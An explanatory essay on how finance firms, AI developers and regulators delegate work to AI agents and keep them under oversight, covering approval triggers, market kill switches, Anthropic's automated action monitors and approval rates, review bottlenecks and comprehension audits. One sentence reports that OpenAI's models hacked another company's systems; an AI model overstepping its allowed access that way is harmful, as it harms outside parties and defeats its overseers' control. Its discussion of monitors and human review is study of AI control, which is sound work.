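Firms have always had to trust people who might not share their aims and whose work they can't fully observe. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, with the owner as the principal and the employee as the agent. Banks deal with it by limiting how much a trader can risk, separating those who trade from those who check the accounts, and delaying bonuses so they can be taken back. Much of this carries over to software. For example, a limit on losses works the same way whether a person or a program places the order.

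The prospect of losing a bonus or going to prison can deter an employee, but not a software agent. However, a bank can test an agent on a thousand simulated crises before deploying it, and keep a complete record of what it did. In draft guidance in June 2026, the FSB suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the idea from the final version in October and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

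Under the final guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The June draft gave the example of payments above a certain size. The amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026).

An approval trigger based on the size of a single transaction is easy to understand but can miss the total. If an agent needs approval for any trade above £1 million, it can still build a position of £50 million without approval by making 500 trades of £100,000. Knight lost its money through millions of small trades. A limit on the running total would prevent this and keep approvals few enough for someone to think about each one. Even then, approval is only as good as the reviewer's information and judgement, which the evidence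 on judges and doctors gives reason to doubt.

Checks before deployment aren't enough either, because an agent's abilities can change when it gets a new tool or a new instruction. Only about half of the firms in the British survey said they kept monitoring their AI systems or reviewed them periodically. Knight's failure also began with a change that nobody retested.

The guidance is not binding, and FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation on the draft, states that the FSB did not intend it as an international standard. GFMA wanted the guidance to keep that status and argued against turning the examples in it into detailed rules. Industry groups usually prefer flexible guidance, but the argument is reasonable here because a rule written for the agents of 2026 could be obsolete within a year.

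British regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Days later the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said firms would have to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

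Reporting near misses may be the most useful of these steps, because a regulator that collects reports from hundreds of firms can notice when the same model has almost caused the same accident at several of them.

### Switching agents off across a market

Breeden went further than the FCA in her speech of 30 June 2026. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for everything agents do. The measures she thought worth studying included circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The speech only raised the possibility of new rules, though some press reports treated it as a signal that they were coming.

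Existing kill switches stop one firm's system, and circuit breakers stop everyone. A switch that stopped only AI agents could remove buyers along with sellers. Suppose that, each minute, faulty agents try to sell 500 shares and sound agents are willing to buy 500 near the current price, while other traders try to sell 300 and are willing to buy 200. The switch would remove the agents' orders on both sides, leaving 300 shares for sale and buyers for only 200.

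| What the regulator switches off | Shares for sale | Shares wanted | Shares without a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Only the faulty agents | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| All AI agents | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Switching off every agent leaves as many shares without a buyer as doing nothing does, but in a much smaller market. The price might fall further because those unsold shares make up a third of all the shares for sale instead of an eighth. Market makers created a similar problem when they withdrew in 2010.

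Stopping agents at an arbitrary moment can also expose their owners to losses. An agent might buy shares and then sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If the switch takes effect between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the protection. Staff would then have to sell the futures by hand in a falling market, and many firms might no longer employ enough people who know how.

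The second row of the table shows that a precise switch could work well, but the regulator would need to know within seconds which orders come from agents, which model each agent uses and which agents are faulty. Exchanges could require every order to record the first two. Identifying faulty agents is much harder, because an agent that sells heavily may be faulty or may have noticed bad news before anyone else.

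A halt for all traders, like those of March 2020, avoids the need to distinguish between traders. It would also give firms time to inspect their agents, but agents that restarted with the same instructions and model might go on selling, as the portfolio insurers did in 1987. During the pause, a firm would need to be able to change an agent's objective or hand its positions to a person.

Neither kind of switch suits a bank run. A freeze could keep a family from money it needs for rent, and customers who expect one have a reason to withdraw sooner. Limiting how fast agents can move money would do less harm than stopping them completely. In the example above, capping the agents' combined withdrawals at £250 million an hour would spread the £2.5 billion over ten hours.

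Breeden also suggested building public aims into the agents. A fund's agent could accept a slightly worse result to avoid selling into a market with few buyers. But a fund whose agent waits will get a lower price than one whose agent sells immediately, so funds have little reason to use such agents unless their rivals must do the same.

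## AI agents in laboratories, companies and governments, 2025 to 2026

Most banks have kept AI agents away from decisions that could lose them a lot of money. The companies that build AI have delegated more, and they have more reason to. They are racing to release better models, and their staff can use each new model before customers do. Much of their work is writing code and running experiments, which agents can increasingly do. If agents speed up this work, a developer that leaves it to people may fall behind on its next model, and then on the later ones it would have helped build.

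### How much research Anthropic delegates

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic used the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Epoch calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

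Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none reached AL5, so people still supervised all the work Anthropic measured.

Claude also made the ratings. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, into categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Two copies of one model could easily share a mistaken idea of what counts as close direction. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-made work, Business Today's *Anthropic says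 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. It thinks other developers could calculate the index from their own data and have a third party validate it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. For now, there is little to compare the index with. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

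A person who approves the output of an AL4 task is in the loop for the result but not the steps that led to it. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down, the agent decides which logs to read and which explanations to test or drop, and the researcher sees only the final answer. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the person to understand the work.

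Anthropic relies mainly on software to monitor its AI agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, Mint reports. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. The figures don't show how many of the others would have worried a human reader, though the number may be very small.

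### How users stop approving

Anthropic's customers have given its agents more freedom too. Its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action by default. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic's researchers, analysed millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users who had run about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

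Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have approved less in advance and stepped in when something looked wrong. Anthropic notes in the same study that part of the change may be users adjusting a default setting to suit them. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

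Six months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default itself for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. An automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users had approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

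Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replacing one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5%. Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the automated check, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

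Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the company benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Even so, the gap is very large, and it fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at checking a long series of mostly correct outputs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

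### When review can't keep up

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each item can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 960 items a day, the reviewer can spend 30 seconds on each, or check 96 properly and leave nine in ten unread. Hiring nine more reviewers would allow five minutes for every item but use up much of the saving from using agents.

AI developers already describe this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee told the company, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", when describing days when everything breaks.

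Better measurements come from an ordinary software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of code changes each engineer completed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months, output per active developer reached 2.1 times its earlier level. Part of that increase was a company-wide trend, and their main estimate links AI use to a 1.46-fold increase.

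The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented, instead of silently approving, fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If these percentages apply to those totals, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

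Despite this, quality did not visibly fall. The share of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Automated review may have caught the errors, or the human approvals it replaced may never have caught many. Either way, the result is evidence against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people stop reading every change.

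He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes. Some faults take years to appear. The change that later ruined Knight Capital sat harmlessly on its servers for seven years, so a count of reverts would have missed it.

The mandate is only weak evidence of competitive pressure, because nothing shows that the company was responding to a particular rival. Individual engineers can face the same pressure more harshly. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to He and colleagues, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

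Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a similar decline in scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But when people did review code, they went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

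Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose 10 of the 960 items are faulty and a reviewer checks 96 at random. The reviewer has about a 65% chance of finding at least one fault, but on average nine of the ten get through. Sampling therefore works well for discovering that a system is making the same mistake repeatedly, but is unlikely to catch a single disastrous error.

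Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether researchers understand their work, instead of checking samples of the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The team must understand the design and the process thoroughly, but it need not explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. A team that fails must stop work on that project until it fixes the problem, and after repeated failures its authority to release anything can be suspended.

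The audits would catch a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every output, which counting approvals can't do. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check more carefully if they might have to explain their work, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable showed less automation bias. But nobody has tried the audits at an AI developer, and a company that adopted them when its rivals didn't would slow its research relative to theirs.

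### Pauses and promises

If competition is driving this delegation, developers should find it hard to slow down alone and should want rules that also bind their rivals. Much of what they said in 2026 fits this. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was ahead, The Next Web reports. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or temporarily stop its work if its closest rivals did the same and outsiders could verify that they had. In an open statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

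Calling for a general slowdown requires nothing of a company until the slowdown begins, and it may suit whichever company is ahead. Companies' actions are better evidence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked another company's systems. So a leading developer could hold back without an agreement, at least briefly. But a pause after an accident also protects a company's reputation, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research permanently. The pause doesn't show that OpenAI could have waited for a year while its rivals kept training.

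In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would set a safe pace for AI on their own. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary. His position left the companies to make any agreement themselves.

The two-firm game shows why Anthropic put so much weight on verification. Each firm earns 10 a year if both review and 4 if both delegate, and a firm that delegates alone earns 12. Suppose they agree to review, but one secretly delegates, and the other finds out after three months and immediately does the same. The cheating firm earns 3 in those three months and 3 in the rest of the year, for a total of 6, which is less than the 10 it would have earned by keeping the agreement. Cheating would earn it more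 than 10 only if the other firm took more than nine months to find out.

Inspectors could therefore be fairly slow and still deter cheating, if a head start is only temporary. But if a better AI model helps its owner build the next one, a few months of secret progress could lead to a lasting advantage. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals to limit this feedback, including a cap on the computing power developers may use to improve capabilities and a compulsory delay before they may use a new model for AI research. A company could break the delay rule entirely in-house, so inspectors would need access to internal records as well as released products.

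Anthropic said in September that it planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

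That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how agents speed up research would help a rival do the same. But competition can therefore limit what the public learns even when a company lets inspectors in. METR was still free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also reports that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing everything would not have settled the question.

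### A minister, some regulators and a delivery app

An official title is poor evidence that an AI system has authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella and said that it would take over decisions on public tenders, but the formal decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it. Showing that Diella makes these decisions would require finding tenders in which it chose the winner and no official could change the result before the government signed the contract.

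Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) intends to become an "agentic regulator", according to National Law Review. One of its agents will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, and look for market abuse in data that grows by a billion rows a day. The FCA also plans to use AI tools to oversee the anti-money-laundering controls of 60,000 legal and accounting firms, a job it takes on in 2028. Britain's competition authority plans agents that detect harm to consumers, and already scans public tenders for signs that bidders have colluded.

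These bodies have no competitors, so they automate mostly to handle their caseloads, as welfare offices did. But the firms they supervise are automating too, and a regulator that reads reports by hand may not keep up. The FCA wants its agents to free supervisors for more complex work, and the competition authority says its technology complements legal and economic analysis, not replaces it.

An agent that only raises alarms can still affect which firms supervisors investigate. If it flags 300 firms and supervisors have time for 50, someone or something has to rank them, and firms it never flags may get no attention. False alarms cause problems too. *The Mills Review*, which recommended that the FCA adopt agents, warned that the FCA would have to set its thresholds so that closer monitoring did not discourage reasonable risk-taking.

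Businesses have given software real managerial authority for years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, points out that ride-hailing and logistics companies use software to allocate jobs, put them in order and set performance targets. For a driver who depends on such a system, a program does much of a manager's work. The paper cites a growing literature that links these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. The companies' owners still set the overall targets, so they have delegated supervision but not control over the company.

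AI developers may be moving towards a similar arrangement for their own staff, with people in charge of the software. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". At the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people set the general direction and look only at exceptions.

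### Choosing what to delegate

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with tasks. They list 11 features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to verify, and whether it can be undone. It matters little who wrote a mathematical proof because proofs are easy to check, but open-ended research is hard to check and so calls for a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

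They also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. The right number of agents per person depends on the task and should be lower for critical work. A company could limit the review bottleneck in advance by counting the people able to supervise agents before deciding how many to run.

The original intention can also get lost when work passes through a long chain of agents, since each may carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule. If every handover preserved the intention 95% of the time, ten in a row would preserve it only about 60% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question requests that are allowed but ambiguous. Too many questions would bring back the constant approvals that users learned to click through, so agents would have to choose well when to ask.

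Sisodia's grid, which sorts financial decisions by their consequences, reversibility and ease of verification, is simpler to use. It can also be applied to a decision at an AI developer. Suppose an agent proposes a change to how the company trains its next model and predicts that it will make training 10% cheaper.

The consequences are serious and hard to reverse. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in a trained model may go undetected, and that removing it means retraining the model. Verification is weak because standard tests can show that the new model scores as well as the old one but may miss a rare, harmful behaviour. A review by another copy of the same model would add little, since Sisodia's grid requires independent verification and both copies may miss the same flaws. People should therefore make the decision, and the agent should mainly gather information and work out possible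 effects.

The company can still delegate part of it. The agent could try the change on a small model that the company will delete afterwards, with a fixed budget and no access to anything else. A mistake there would do little harm and be reversible, and automatic limits could contain it, so the agent could run the trial without asking. If small trials predicted the behaviour of large models well, and a separate team could reproduce the results, the company would have a strong way to verify the change. The agent could then prepare the full change for a person to approve.

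The answer depends on who judges whether the verification is strong. A team trying to release a model before a rival has a reason to judge generously, so someone without that deadline should decide. The person who approves the change also needs enough time to understand it. Otherwise the company could follow the grid exactly and still rely on a 30-second review.
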